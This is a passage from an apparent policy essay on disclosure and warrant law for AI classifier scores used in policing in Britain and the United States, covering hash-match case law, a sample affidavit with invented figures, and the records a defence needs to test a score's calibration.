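Police guidance on AI is mostly voluntary. In 2023, the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant that commits forces to lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust use of AI. The College of Policing publishes professional guidance on data-driven technologies. None of this gives defendants a right to see a calibration test, so they have to rely on disclosure law to obtain one.

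In June 2026, the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre at the College. It has £75 million over three years and is meant to bring AI to all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). The same month, Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology. Cardoso (2026), writing for the campaign group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, accepts that a new law for every tool would be impractical, but objects that police have introduced AI for years without any governance or oversight. This is overstated, because police have disclosure and data protection duties. Her objection is stronger for the stage before a case reaches court, because most flagged items never lead to a prosecution and no defence lawyer examines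 them.

### United States

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched a file, police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing significant beyond what the company learned. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has matched its hash but no employee has opened it.

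| Case | Court | Warrant needed to open the file? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No | Opening the file only confirmed what the hash match had already indicated |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No | The match made it virtually certain what the detective would see |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | No Google employee had viewed the files, so the agent learned more than Google had |
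| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes | The match did not allow police to go further than Google and look at the image |

Maher won on the warrant question but still lost his appeal, because the court found that the police had acted in good faith. Wilson also won on that question, and his conviction was overturned.

All four cases involved matches with known files. A classifier's flag on a new picture is much weaker evidence, and even the courts that sided with the police would struggle to call it a virtual certainty. An officer who opens a picture flagged by the invented unit's software finds a harmless one about half the time.

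The rule in *Wilson* and *Maher* creates the situation in which a calibrated score could be most useful in law. Police may not look at the picture before they have a warrant, so they can't replace the score with a description. The Second Circuit accepted that a hash match may well supply probable cause for a warrant to open the file. For a classifier, the affidavit could include a passage like this one, with invented details:

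> No person has viewed this picture. The provider's software flagged it as apparent child sexual abuse material. Trained reviewers examined 300 other pictures that the software had given the same score. Of these, 96 met the legal definition and 204 did not. The software did not analyse messages or account history. We ask for permission to open this file only.

A judge could reasonably grant a request to open one file but refuse a search of the whole account on the same evidence. Opening one file is a small intrusion, and the result shows whether there is reason to go further.

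If the officer had written "flagged with 90% confidence" while knowing about the 204 harmless pictures, the warrant would be open to challenge. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant by showing that the affidavit contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood without which there would have been no probable cause. Lower courts apply the same rule to misleading omissions.

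None of this works if the defence never learns that police used software. Laperruque describes several car stops in which officers concealed an AI tip by giving another reason for the stop, a practice known as parallel construction. The true reason emerged only because drivers asked questions or a case reached court.

### What the defence needs to test a score

A fair test can require information about the software itself. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police had used face recognition to find a robbery suspect, and a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to hand over information about the software, including its error rates and how it worked. Warren and colleagues want such disclosure to be normal, with defence lawyers getting full access to the AI tools and the reasoning used.

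For a content score, a unit should keep the following for every item that leads to an intrusive step:

| Record | What the defence can check |
|---|---|
| Model name and version, settings and any prompt | Whether the same software gives the same score again |
| The exact input and its cryptographic hash | Whether the score belongs to this file, and what context the software lacked |
| Raw score, calibrated probability and the correction applied | Whether an officer or a judge saw 90% when the evidence supported 32% |
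| Threshold on that date and who chose it | Why police opened this item |
| Validation sample, its dates, labels and results by type of content | Whether anyone tested the software on items like this one |
| Outputs of other systems that went into the score | Whether the case file counts one signal twice |
| Who saw the score and when, their first judgement, their decision and its written grounds | Whether the officer had reasons apart from the score |

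The version matters because suppliers update their software. Suppose version 3 gave the picture 0.90 in March, and version 4 gives it 0.55 at the time of the trial. Neither version is necessarily faulty. Whether police had good grounds in March depends on the score from version 3 and how well that version was calibrated then, and nobody can check this if the supplier has deleted that version. Units that use a language model through an outside company face this problem more often, because the company can withdraw a model at short notice. They should at least save the complete prompt and answer.

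A defence expert can test a score's calibration without seeing the abuse images, which the unit can't simply hand over because they are illegal to possess. The test needs only scores and outcomes, so the unit can provide a spreadsheet with 300 rows, each with a score, a review date and a decision, and the expert can recalculate the 32% from that. To check the reviewers' decisions as well, the expert could examine a sample of the images on police premises.

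Commercial secrecy is a harder obstacle. More than half of the 70 British tools come from commercial vendors, so the force that has to disclose how a tool works often doesn't know. Its contract should require the supplier to keep old versions and let a court-approved expert run them. A police contributor to the PROBabLE Futures workshop similarly said that a force using face recognition should have a clear policy and a testing record ready before anyone asks for them at trial.

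The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but police need to keep their records for longer. In 2023, Swedish police were still dealing with reports that dated back to 2018. The English code of practice ties retention to the case, and after a conviction police must keep relevant material at least until the person leaves custody. A unit could keep its scores for the same period.

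Staff sometimes use tools that leave no records. Derbyshire Constabulary has been investigated over alleged misuse of AI, and TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization* points out that when staff use an unapproved tool, the force has no record of what they asked it or what it returned. The article's writer sells investigation software, so he has an interest in promoting approved tools, but he is right about the missing records. If an officer pastes a suspect's chat into a public chatbot and asks how likely it is to be grooming, the answer may shape the investigation, and the prosecution can't disclose it unless the officer kept a copy.
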